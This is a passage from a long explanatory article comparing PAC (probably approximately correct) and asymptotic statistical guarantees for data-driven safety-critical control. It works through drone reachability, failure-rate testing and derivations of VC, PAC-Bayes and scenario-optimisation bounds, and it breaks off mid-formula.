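# PAC guarantees and asymptotic guarantees for learning-based safety-critical control

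## What are PAC and asymptotic guarantees, and why does control need them?

PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantees and asymptotic guarantees are two kinds of statistical support for a claim learned from data. A PAC guarantee limits the probability of error at the sample size actually used, while an asymptotic guarantee describes only what happens as the data grow without limit. The difference matters in safety-critical control, which covers aircraft, cars and other machines whose failures can injure people. Engineers in this field often learn a controller, or the evidence that it is safe, from measurements and simulations.

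Suppose an engineer must determine where a drone could be in five seconds, but has only a simulator of its dynamics. In *Contributions to the Statistical Foundation of Data-driven Control*, Devonport (2023) works through such a problem for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its state, the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, has six entries: horizontal position, altitude, tilt and the rate at which each changes. A controller is a rule that turns the state into motor commands. A disturbance is anything that pushes the drone off its intended course, such as a gust. Devonport also counts the motor thrust and the commanded angle as disturbances, each constant during a run and known only to within a range.

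A safety constraint is a condition that the state must satisfy, for example that the drone stays on the near side of a wall. To check it at five seconds, the engineer would like to know the reachable set, which contains every state the drone can reach at that time from any allowed initial state under any allowed disturbance. If no state in that set lies beyond the wall, the drone cannot be beyond the wall at that time.

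The engineer cannot compute the reachable set without usable equations, but can run the simulator many times. The engineer picks a starting state and a disturbance at random for each run, and the run's end point is one sample. The samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if the engineer draws each pair afresh from the same distribution. These draws need not imitate real gusts. Devonport points out that the problem may involve no chance, and the random draws are then a consistent rule for choosing test cases.

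The engineer now fits a set R̂ around the end points to estimate the reachable set. Its violation probability V(R̂) is the probability that a new run, drawn in the same way, ends outside R̂. The term also covers the probability that a new sample breaks a safety constraint. Finding V(R̂) exactly by simulation would take infinitely many runs.

### Two layers of probability

For a chosen accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, a PAC guarantee has the form

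Pᴺ[ V(R̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where Pᴺ is the probability over the N samples that produced R̂. Read aloud: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the data lead to a set that a fresh sample misses with probability at most ε.

The inner probability is over the next run, and the outer probability is over the runs already made. The outer probability is needed because the sampled runs may be unrepresentative. By bad luck, every simulated run might start near hover and meet a weak disturbance, and a set fitted to those runs would be far too small. Devonport compares the two probabilities to a forecaster who is 95% sure that there is a 50% chance of sun.

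For the drone, Devonport sets ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹. To estimate only horizontal position and altitude, the method then needs 32,292 runs, which took 78 seconds on a laptop. After these runs, the engineer can state that a new run will end outside the set with probability at most 5%, and the procedure fails with probability at most one in a billion. The number of runs needed does not depend on how the end points are distributed, so the guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any distribution as long as the samples are i.i.d. The guarantee still allows the drone to end outside the set in 5% of runs, so if the drone hits a wall in those runs, the engineer will want a smaller ε.

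### Consistency and asymptotic normality

Asymptotic guarantees are easiest to see where the unknown is a single number. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, use the system

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + wₜ

in which x might be the drone's deviation from its hover height. At each step the deviation shrinks by an unknown factor a, which lies between −1 and 1, and a random push w, normally distributed with variance 1, adds to it. The engineer records T steps and takes as the estimate â the value that best predicts each deviation from the one before, in the sense of least squares.

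The estimate is consistent if, for every ε > 0,

P( |â − a| > ε ) → 0 as T → ∞.

Under an asymptotic guarantee, the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the sample size T grows. The guarantee does not bound the error at any particular sample size, such as T = 1,000.

Asymptotic normality is a stronger property. As T grows, the distribution of √T·(â − a) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 − a². This gives the shape of the error distribution as well as the rate at which the error shrinks, and engineers routinely use it to compute error bars. If a is 0.9, the normal approximation puts â within 0.02 of the truth with 95% probability after about 1,825 steps. But because the theorem concerns the limit, the error bar at 1,825 steps is what Tsiamis and colleagues call a heuristic. It may be excellent, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

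They compare this with a finite-sample result for the same system. The error exceeds ε with probability at most δ once T passes both a minimum "burn-in" time and c·((1 − a²)/ε²)·log(1/δ), where c is a constant independent of the system, ε and δ. With the figures above, the second threshold is about 1,423c steps. The two answers have almost the same form, and the practical difference is c, which tends to be large. A proof that covers every sample size past the burn-in therefore needs much more data than the normal approximation does.

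This finite-sample result differs from the drone's guarantee in two ways. Its ε is a distance between two numbers, not a probability, so the result has only one layer of probability. It also assumes a linear system with normally distributed noise, so it is not distribution-free even though it holds at finite sample sizes.

### The certainty of a correct model

Control engineers have an older way to establish safety that doesn't use probability. Given equations for the drone and limits on the disturbances, they can compute a set that provably contains every reachable state. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021) name the loss of this soundness as the main disadvantage of working from data. In return, data-driven methods apply to any system an engineer can simulate or measure.

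In the PAC inequality, a model-based proof sets both ε and δ to zero. Devonport's thesis also describes intermediate cases, in which quantitative knowledge of the probabilities, such as a known density or a bound on the moments, can remove δ, and still stronger knowledge of the system can remove ε. Both remain when the engineer assumes only qualitative facts and estimates every quantity from data. The two error terms therefore reflect missing knowledge, and a model-based proof avoids them only as long as its model is right. If the real gusts exceed the modelled limits, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the drone.

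### The argument of 2021

In the introduction to *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, a paper on learning a finite-state stand-in for a system with unknown dynamics, Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) briefly argue that PAC bounds are the suitable kind of guarantee for statistical approaches to control. They say that classical asymptotic guarantees apply only in the limit of infinite data, whereas PAC guarantees bound the probability of error with finite data and hold for any distribution. Control needs both properties because "random variables are propagated through unknown functions" and because any guarantee has to rest on the available data.

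In the drone example, the engineer knows the distribution of starting altitudes exactly if they draw them uniformly between 0.3 and 2 metres. But the simulator acts as an unknown function, because it runs each starting state through five seconds of dynamics that the engineer cannot inspect. The end points might form one cloud or several, with sharp edges or a long thin tail. Knowing the starting distribution therefore does not justify assuming that the end points follow a normal distribution or any other named one.

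As evidence that the approach already had a following, Devonport and colleagues cite three uses:

- reachability analysis, in two papers by Devonport and Arcak that estimate reachable sets from simulated runs;
- model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans over a short horizon, applies the first input and plans again, with a paper by Hewing and Zeilinger as the example;
- safety verification of autonomous vehicles, with two papers on DryVR, a software tool that checks driving systems partly through simulation.

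These citations show that engineers were using PAC analysis by 2021, but not whether it served them better than the alternatives would have. The answer may differ among the three fields.

The argument also combines two premises that can hold independently. Finite data are a reason to want a guarantee with a stated error at a stated sample size, while unknown functions are a reason to want one that is distribution-free. The result of Tsiamis and colleagues for the scalar system gives an error at a stated sample size but is not distribution-free. Some asymptotic results are distribution-free but don't give an error at any stated sample size. For example, for any fixed set, the share of i.i.d. runs that end outside it converges to the violation probability, whatever the distribution. A PAC bound adds a single sample size that works for all distributions at once.

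### Where the two kinds of guarantee come from

The PAC framework comes from computer science, where Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted a precise account of how a machine could acquire a concept without anyone programming it in. The learner sees examples from a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature". A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm can, in polynomially many steps, produce a recognition program that is probably almost right. Valiant used one parameter, h, to bound both the probability of failure and the error, so that with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program misses at most a fraction 1/h of the examples it should accept. He noted that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later work uses two, ε and δ.

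One of Valiant's illustrations resembles the drone problem. An urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone wants a sample that misses only types that together make up at most 1% of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + log h) draws are enough, where h = 100 for a 1% limit. For ten types that is 2,921 draws, which succeed with probability above 99% whatever the proportions and however many marbles the urn holds. If the types are ten squares on a map and the marbles are end points of simulated runs, then after 2,921 runs, with probability above 99%, a new run has at most a 1% chance of ending in a square that no earlier run reached. Valiant cared about computing time as much as error, but the control literature has mostly adopted only the error bounds.

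Asymptotic theory reached control by a different route, through system identification, which builds models of dynamic systems from records of their inputs and outputs. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* calls mathematical statistics and time-series analysis in many respects the "mother" field of the subject. In 1943, Mann and Wald worked out the asymptotic theory of least squares for systems like the scalar one above. In 1965, Åström and Bohlin brought maximum likelihood estimation into control, along with statisticians' proofs of its consistency and asymptotic normality. From the mid-1970s, the field settled on a closely related approach, which picks the model with the smallest prediction errors. Faster computers had made it practical to search for that model.

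The theory also had what *System Identification Overview* (Ljung, 2013) calls "very nice optimal properties". If the candidate models include the true system, the estimate asymptotically has the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can achieve. If they do not, the estimate converges to the best approximation among them. Engineers could also use formulas for the variance to choose input signals for their experiments. For comparing methods and designing experiments, an exact result in the limit was often more useful than a loose one at a given sample size.

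Some formulas from this tradition contain the sample size and can be mistaken for finite-sample guarantees. Akaike's criterion, in a form that Ljung quotes, estimates that a model with d parameters fitted to N data points will have a mean squared error on new data about 1 + 2d/N times its error on the data used to fit it. With ten parameters and 1,000 points, the error on new data is about 2% higher. The formula approximates an average and has no failure probability δ. Ljung also gives a bound from Vapnik's statistical learning theory that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the field's own surveys included both kinds of result.

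Researchers in system identification have also criticized the reliance on asymptotic results. Ooi, Campi and Weyer (2002), in *Non-Asymptotic Quality Assessment of the Least Squares Estimate*, observed that real identification problems have only finitely many data points, while almost all results in stochastic identification concerned infinitely many. Carè, Csáji and colleagues, in *Finite-Sample System Identification*, add that confidence regions from asymptotic theory can sometimes be misleading, though in many circumstances they resemble the rigorous ones in size and shape. Few of these critics want to discard asymptotic theory. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, write that it describes performance in the limit "often very accurately" and offer finite-sample bounds as a complement, a milder position than Devonport,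 Saoud and Arcak take for safety-critical control.

For the drone, a PAC guarantee requires 32,292 runs when estimating two states and 2,009,600 when estimating all six. Keeping to two states but tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the requirement to about 427,000 runs by Devonport's formula. An asymptotic method would let the engineer stop far sooner, but no theorem would back its error bar at that sample size. The case for PAC bounds in control therefore depends on what each guarantee establishes for the data an engineer actually has, and on how many samples and what assumptions it requires.

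## What does each guarantee promise with finite data?

With finite data, a PAC guarantee gives a sample size that is large enough for every distribution, while consistency promises only that each distribution has some size that is large enough. The two statements can contain the same inequality and differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers:

- PAC guarantee: for every ε and δ there is an N such that, for every distribution P, Pⁿ[ error ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ whenever n ≥ N.
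- Consistency: for every ε, every δ and every distribution P, there is an N such that Pⁿ[ error ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ whenever n ≥ N.

Under consistency, N may depend on P. An engineer who does not know P cannot calculate N, and so cannot tell whether the problem needs 1,000 runs or a billion.

Both statements hold for the share of test runs that fail. When the engineer wants to learn a whole rule from the data, one can hold without the other.

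### Rules that are consistent for every distribution

Suppose the engineer wants to predict from the drone's starting condition whether a run will end in a crash. They divide the starting conditions into K cells, and runs that start in the same cell always end the same way. A simple learner records the outcome for each cell it has seen and guesses "safe" for any cell it has not seen. If each run starts in a cell chosen uniformly at random, the probability that the next run starts in a cell that none of the n earlier runs visited is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

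For any K this probability shrinks to zero as n grows, so the table is consistent. But no single number of runs brings it down to 1% for every K, since that takes about 4.6 million runs with a million cells and about 4.6 billion with a billion cells.

More sophisticated learners have the same limitation. In 1977, the statistician Charles Stone proved that some rules are consistent for every distribution of the data, a property called universal or distribution-free consistency. According to *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), the result "stunned the nonparametric community." One such rule predicts the majority outcome among the k earlier runs with the most similar starting conditions. In *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994), the only conditions on k are that it grows without limit and that k/n shrinks to zero.

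Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no learner can promise a useful error bound for every distribution at a fixed sample size. For any rule and any fixed n, some distribution makes the rule's expected error almost as bad as a coin toss, even though a perfect rule exists for that distribution. The proof resembles the table example. Take K equally likely cells and let a fair coin decide, once and for all, whether each cell is safe. In a cell that the data never reached, any prediction is wrong with probability one half. The expected error, averaged over all the ways the coin could have fallen, is therefore at least

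½ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

and at least one assignment of outcomes is as bad as the average. With n = 100 million runs and K = 10 billion cells, the bound is 0.495.

The theorem does not contradict Stone's because the bad distribution depends on n. If the engineer keeps the distribution fixed and collects more data, a universally consistent rule eventually learns it, though this can take a very long time. Devroye and colleagues also prove that, for any learner and any sequence of numbers that starts no higher than 1/16 and decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution for which the learner's expected error is at or above the sequence at every sample size.

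A drone's behaviour usually changes gradually with its starting condition, so a coin toss in every cell is an unlikely description of it. But the problem remains under familiar assumptions about shape. One of the book's exercises is to prove both theorems when the points with one of the two labels form a convex region of the plane, meaning one without dents or holes. This is possible because, if the K starting conditions lie on a circle, any selection of them fits in a convex region that contains none of the others. The coin can therefore still decide each point separately.

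PAC guarantees avoid Devroye's result by guaranteeing less. One way is to limit the family of rules or sets from which the learner chooses. The usual measure of a family's size is its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that its members can divide into two groups in every possible way. Convex regions have infinite VC dimension, as the circle example shows, whereas ellipses have a finite one. If the family contains a perfect rule, the best achievable worst-case error is of the order of the VC dimension divided by n, and if the dimension is infinite, the worst case does not improve as n grows. Another way is to leave the learner unrestricted and test its result on fresh runs. Devroye's theorem rules out guaranteeing in advance that learning will succeed on every system, but an engineer can still measure afterwards whether it succeeded on the system at hand.

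### A thousand tests of one controller

Suppose a finished controller has a true failure rate p of 0.001. An engineer who does not know p tests the controller in M = 1,000 independent runs. The expected number of failures is one, but the probability of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

The interval in most statistics textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of an average of many independent observations approaches a normal distribution. If p̂ is the share of runs that failed, the 95% interval for p is

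p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/M ).

With zero failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the 95% interval is [0, 0]. Taken literally, this means 95% confidence that the controller never fails.

The coverage of an interval is the probability, over repeated series of tests, that it contains the true value. For this controller, the possible results are:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Probability | Textbook 95% interval | Exact 95% upper bound |
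|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | [0, 0] | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 36.8% | [0, 0.0030] | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 18.4% | [0, 0.0048] | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 6.1% | [0, 0.0064] | 0.0077 |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | varies | above 0.0077 |

The table replaces negative lower limits with zero. The textbook interval contains 0.001 when between one and five runs fail, so its real coverage is about 63%, rather than the nominal 95%. Nearly all the misses come from series with no failures, in which the engineer underestimates the danger. A one-sided upper limit from the same approximation is also zero in those series.

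The exact bound in the last column needs no approximation. If the controller's failure rate were greater than ε, the probability of M successful runs in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ᴹ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound after zero failures:

ε = 1 − δ^(1/M).

For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.00299. The PAC guarantee is that an engineer who states "the failure rate is at most 0.00299" after every failure-free series of 1,000 trials will be wrong with probability below 5%, whatever the true rate is.

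The same argument gives the number of tests to plan for. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the probability of M successes is at most e^(−εM), and this is no larger than δ when

M ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

To support a failure rate of at most ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the engineer needs 2,996 runs without a failure. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises that to 20,724 runs, about seven times as many. Lowering ε by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many runs, so the number of runs depends far more on ε than on δ.

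To pass reliably, the controller must also have a true failure rate well below the claimed one. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001 completes 2,996 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.0001 does so about 74% of the time.

### When some tests fail

If k of the M runs fail, the engineer can ask how high the failure rate could be before so few failures became implausible. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, use this calculation, known as binomial tail inversion, to check estimated reachable sets on fresh samples. For a true failure rate e, the probability of k or fewer failures is

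Bin(k, M, e) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(M, j) eʲ (1 − e)ᴹ⁻ʲ,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. The upper bound is the largest e for which this probability is still at least δ. It has no simple formula in general, but a computer finds it quickly because the probability falls steadily as e rises. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − e)ᴹ and the bound to the one above.

The number of failures affects how quickly the bound tightens with more testing. If no runs fail, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/M. If a steady share of runs fails, the gap between the bound and the observed share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√M, as in the central limit theorem.

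The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) is the two-sided version. It allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side, and after 1,000 runs without a failure it is [0, 0.0037]. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, confirm that its coverage never falls below the nominal level, but call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on that guarantee. For the controller in the example, the interval's coverage is 98%.

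Dietrich and colleagues, by contrast, call the one-sided bound "virtually, perfectly tight". Both descriptions can be right, because the bound's tightness depends on the true failure rate, p. If p were just above 0.00299, the bound would fail in almost exactly 5% of test series. At p = 0.001 it never fails, since even the lowest possible bound, 0.00299, is above the true rate. Using this slack to shorten the interval would require knowing p. Other intervals have coverage closer to 95% on average, but their coverage falls below 95% for some values of p.

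### Why the normal approximation is worst for rare failures

The textbook interval can also have low coverage with numbers other than those that gave 63% in the example. Brown and colleagues calculated its coverage for a failure rate of 0.005, which they consider realistic for defects in industrial production. Coverage climbs steadily to 94.5% at 591 tests, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% by 953 tests and falls to 85.2% at 954, with further drops at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876.

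These jumps happen because the number of failures is a whole number. One failure in 591 runs gives an upper limit just above 0.005, while one in 592 gives a limit just below it. About 15% of test series contain exactly one failure, and the extra run makes all of their intervals miss the true rate of 0.005.

Brown and colleagues also state two limits that show why the order of quantifiers matters. The coverage of the textbook interval approaches 95% as the number of tests grows, for any fixed p between 0 and 1, but if the number of tests is fixed, the coverage approaches zero as p does. If engineers improved the controller in the example until it failed in only 0.01% of runs, 1,000 tests would produce no failures 90% of the time, and the coverage would fall from 63% to below 10%.

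The approximation therefore gets worse as the controller gets safer. A normal distribution is symmetric and continuous, but when the expected number of failures is one, the actual count is zero or one about three-quarters of the time, and its distribution has a long right tail. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put 16% of its probability on a negative number of failures. The interval's width is also estimated from the observed failures, so a test with no failures gives no usable estimate of it.

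Textbooks warn about this. Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular ones and found conditions such as that the expected numbers of failures and successes must both be at least 5, or both at least 10. An engineer cannot check these two conditions without knowing p, and neither is strict enough. Even as the number of tests grows without limit, the worst coverage is at most 87.5% under the first and 92.6% under the second, because p can shrink as the number of tests grows. The expected number of failures then stays at 5 or 10, and the distribution of the count never approaches a normal distribution.

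### From a limit to a finite sample

The Berry–Esseen theorem turns the central limit theorem into a statement about finite samples by limiting the error of the normal approximation. Take n independent observations from one distribution, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, and let β be the average of their absolute values cubed. In the form given by He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, the theorem is

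supₓ | P( (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n ≤ x ) − Φ(x) | ≤ C·β/√n,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The left side is the largest error the approximation makes in any probability of this kind.

Mathematicians have proved the theorem with C = 0.4690 for all distributions and all n. For observations with only two possible values, such as failure and success, Schulz proved that C can be as low as 0.4097. For a failure rate p,

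β = ( p² + (1 − p)² ) / √( p(1 − p) ),

which is 31.6 when p is 0.001. With 1,000 tests, √n is also 31.6, so the bound on the error is 0.41. An event to which the normal approximation gives a probability of 95% is then certain to have a probability of only 54%. The bound is loose, but the approximation really is poor here. Its largest actual error is about 0.24, because the controller has one failure or none in 74% of series while the normal distribution gives 50%.

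The engineer would need about 1.7 million tests to bring the bound down to 0.01. The exact binomial bound is valid from the first test.

For a small failure rate p, the Berry–Esseen bound is close to 0.41 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. The bound gives one sample size for a whole range of failure rates only if the engineer can rule out rates near zero, which are the rates they hope to have. The theorem makes the normal approximation rigorous at finite sample sizes, but not distribution-free in the way the binomial bound is.

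Research on the constant C also shows that a result can have the right order of quantifiers and still not be useful. Esseen proved that no constant below 0.4097 works for every distribution. Mathematicians have long conjectured that 0.4097 itself does, and He and Cheng proved this for all sample sizes beyond a threshold that is the same for every distribution. Their threshold is about 2·exp(10¹⁷), which has about 43 quadrillion digits. They did not try to find the smallest threshold, and it is still unknown whether the constant works at every sample size.

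### Does the worst case describe a real system?

A guarantee for every distribution must cover the hardest one, which may look nothing like the engineer's system. Antos and Lugosi (1998) point out that in the standard worst-case results on learning, the hardest distribution may differ for each sample size, so these results do not describe how the error falls as an engineer collects more data from one system.

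*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) develops this objection into a theory. Researchers usually plot a learning curve, which shows how a rule's error on new data falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. Each distribution has its own curve, and a PAC bound describes only the upper edge of all these curves, which is the highest error at each n. Every curve may fall exponentially while the upper edge falls no faster than 1/n, because the worst distribution can change with n.

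Bousquet and colleagues therefore keep the distribution fixed. A family of rules is learnable at a universal rate R if one algorithm has expected error at most C·R(cn) for every distribution P and every sample size n, where the positive constants C and c may depend on P. They assume that the family contains rules with error arbitrarily close to zero. They prove that, for any nontrivial family, either the best rate is exponential, the best rate is 1/n, or convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

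A small change to the drone problem can change the rate at which it can be learned. Suppose the drone crashes whenever it starts below some unknown height. An algorithm can learn that height at an exponential rate if it is a whole number of centimetres, but if it can be any real number, no algorithm can beat 1/n for every distribution. Some families with infinite VC dimension are still learnable at an exponential rate, even though no PAC guarantee is possible for them.

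Later work covers noisy data, where even the best rule makes some mistakes. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) studies the common method of choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The gap between that rule's error and the lowest possible error in the family of rules shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) allows any learning algorithm and adds a fourth possible rate, slightly slower than exponential.

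These rates explain why learning often works better in practice than PAC theory predicts, but they cannot replace a PAC bound in a safety claim. An example from Bousquet and colleagues' paper shows why. Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate rules for predicting crashes, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that agrees with all n runs. If the smallest error rate among the imperfect rules is ε, the probability that any of them agrees with all n runs is at most 100(1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.4% after 1,000 runs. With ε = 0.0001, reaching the same level takes about 100,000 runs. The bound falls exponentially in both cases, but the engineer does not know ε, because it depends on the distribution.

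A PAC bound uses the same inequality and lets the engineer choose ε. After 757 runs, with probability at least 95%, every surviving rule has an error of at most 1%. This doesn't establish when the error will reach zero, but the engineer can apply the bound without knowing the distribution.

The worst-case rate can also apply when the distribution is fixed. For every finite VC dimension d, Antos and Lugosi constructed a family of rules such that, for any learning algorithm, some fixed distribution keeps the expected error above roughly d/(2n) at infinitely many sample sizes n. For such families, the universal rate improves on the PAC rate by at most a constant factor.

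The objection matters more when the bound has to cover more possibilities. The drone's 32,292 runs are enough for any distribution of end points, and the actual distribution might have needed far fewer. The binomial bound only has to allow for an unknown failure rate. After 1,000 runs without a failure, its worst case is a controller that fails in about 0.3% of runs, which an engineer could easily have built.

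## How are PAC bounds derived?

Most PAC bounds build on the calculation for testing a finished controller. An object whose violation probability is above ε passes all N independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is valid only if the engineer fixed the object before running the tests. If they chose it using the same N runs, they may have picked it because it happens to fit those runs, so the bound must also cover the other objects they could have picked. Methods count these alternatives differently, which largely determines how much data they need.

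Unless stated otherwise, the sample sizes below are for ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At these values, a finished controller needs 270 runs without a failure.

### A finite list of candidates

The earlier bound for 100 crash-prediction rules came from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For M candidate controllers, the probability that any with a failure rate above ε survives N runs is likewise at most M(1 − ε)ᴺ, which is no larger than δ when

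N ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A million candidates need 553 runs, only about twice as many as one candidate, because M enters through its logarithm.

If even the best candidate sometimes fails, the engineer has to bound the gap between its observed and true failure rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate of a fixed candidate exceeds the observed one by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). The union bound then gives

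N ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²),

or 5,527 runs for a million candidates. Halving ε doubles the first requirement but quadruples the second.

The engineer needs a similar correction even if every candidate gets its own fresh tests. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the example of 100 identical control policies. An engineer computes an upper bound on the cost of each and runs the policy with the lowest bound, which is the one whose tests happened to go best. If each bound holds with probability exactly 95%, the lowest one holds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

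To restore the guarantee for m policies, they replace δ in each separate bound with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), which is close to δ/m. They tested this on a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain density and friction. In each repetition, they simulated 20 plans 30 times each and chose one. Over 500 repetitions, only the corrected bound met its 80% confidence target.

### The VC bound

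The union bound over candidates fails when there are infinitely many candidates, such as when the engineer can choose any ellipse. But many ellipses contain exactly the same sample points. A class with VC dimension d can pick out at most (eN/d)ᵈ different subsets of N points, where N is at least d and e is about 2.718. For large N, this is far fewer than all 2ᴺ subsets.

The proof has to connect this count to points that the engineer has not yet drawn. It does so by imagining a second sample of N runs. If a set contains the whole first sample but has a violation probability above ε, it will probably miss at least εN/2 points of the second. Now pool the two samples and split them again at random. The probability that all the missed points land in the second half is at most 2^(−εN/2). The 2N points have at most (2eN/d)ᵈ relevant subsets, so for N above 8/ε the probability of a misleading first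 sample is at most

2 · (2eN/d)ᵈ · 2^(−εN/2).

The last factor shrinks exponentially and eventually outweighs the growth of the middle one. Devonport and colleagues use a sharper version, in which it is enough that

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)).

For d = 10 this is 8,205 samples. The drone's 32,292 runs come from the same formula with d = 45, the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree 8 in two variables. The one-in-a-billion confidence requirement accounts for only about 2,200 of those runs, and the size of the class accounts for the rest. A polynomial of degree 8 in six variables has 3,003 coefficients, so the full state needs two million runs.

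The VC bound applies to any set in the class that contains all the samples, however badly the algorithm chose it. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) states that covering the whole class in this way often makes such bounds too loose for safety-critical control.

### PAC-Bayes

In a union bound, the engineer doesn't have to divide δ equally among the candidates. Before seeing the data, they can give each candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and allow it a share δ·P(h) of the failure probability. A candidate that passes every test then needs

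N ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/ε

samples. A candidate that the engineer considered likely from the start needs few samples, while a surprising one needs many.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinite classes. The engineer starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution P over designs, and uses the data to choose another distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one design h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the formula above.

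Devonport and colleagues use a version due to Seeger. Let r̂ be the failure rate on the observed samples, averaged over designs drawn from Q, and r the corresponding failure rate on new samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(r̂‖r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((N + 1)/δ))/N,

where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) compares two failure rates. The proof starts with a single fixed design, for which the average of e^(N·kl) over all possible data sets is at most N + 1. By Markov's inequality, the average of this quantity over the prior is at most (N + 1)/δ, except with probability δ. A general inequality then carries the result from P to Q, at a cost of KL(Q‖P).

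If none of the designs in Q fails on any sample, the bound requires 589 samples for a divergence of 10 and 2,371 for a divergence of 100. The bound does not depend on the VC dimension, so it also applies to classes whose VC dimension is infinite. But a poorly chosen prior makes the divergence large, and the engineer cannot calculate the divergence before collecting data. Devonport and colleagues therefore sample in batches until the bound is tight enough.

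The theorem also applies to a randomly drawn design, while an engineer usually wants to certify one particular design. Devonport and colleagues therefore return a central set, built so that any point outside it is also outside at least 31.7% of the random sets. Its violation probability is then at most 3.15 times the average for the random sets, so certifying a violation probability of at most 5% requires an average below about 1.6%. Even so, PAC-Bayes needs an order of magnitude fewer samples than the VC bound in some of their examples.

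### Convex scenario optimisation

In scenario optimisation, the engineer chooses d numbers, the decision variables, to minimise a cost while satisfying the safety constraint on each of N samples. One example is the smallest disc that contains N end points, which has three decision variables: two coordinates for the centre, and the radius. At most three of the points hold the disc in place, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. More generally, if the problem is convex, at most d samples determine its solution. (In a convex problem, any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and costs no more than the same blend of their costs.)

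A simple proof applies the union bound to groups of samples. Any d samples determine a design, and the other N − d samples are fresh tests of it. The probability that any of these designs has a violation probability above ε and still passes its tests is at most

C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

For d = 10, about 1,400 samples bring this below 10⁻⁶.

Symmetry among the samples gives a sharper bound on the average violation probability. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives it by adding one new sample to the original N. The new sample can violate the old solution only if it is one of the samples that determine the solution for all N + 1. At most d samples determine that solution, and all N + 1 are equally likely to be among them, so the average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1).

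A PAC guarantee must also limit how far the violation probability can rise above its average. Campi and Garatti proved that

Pᴺ[ V > ε ] ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The right side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N trials with failure rate ε. With one decision variable it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as for a finished controller. With ten, it requires 643 samples, for which the average violation probability is at most about 1.6%. A simpler condition that is always sufficient,

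N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

gives 953.

Sometimes a few extreme samples make the design very conservative, and the engineer would like to drop them. If they drop k samples, where k is a number fixed in advance, the condition becomes

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

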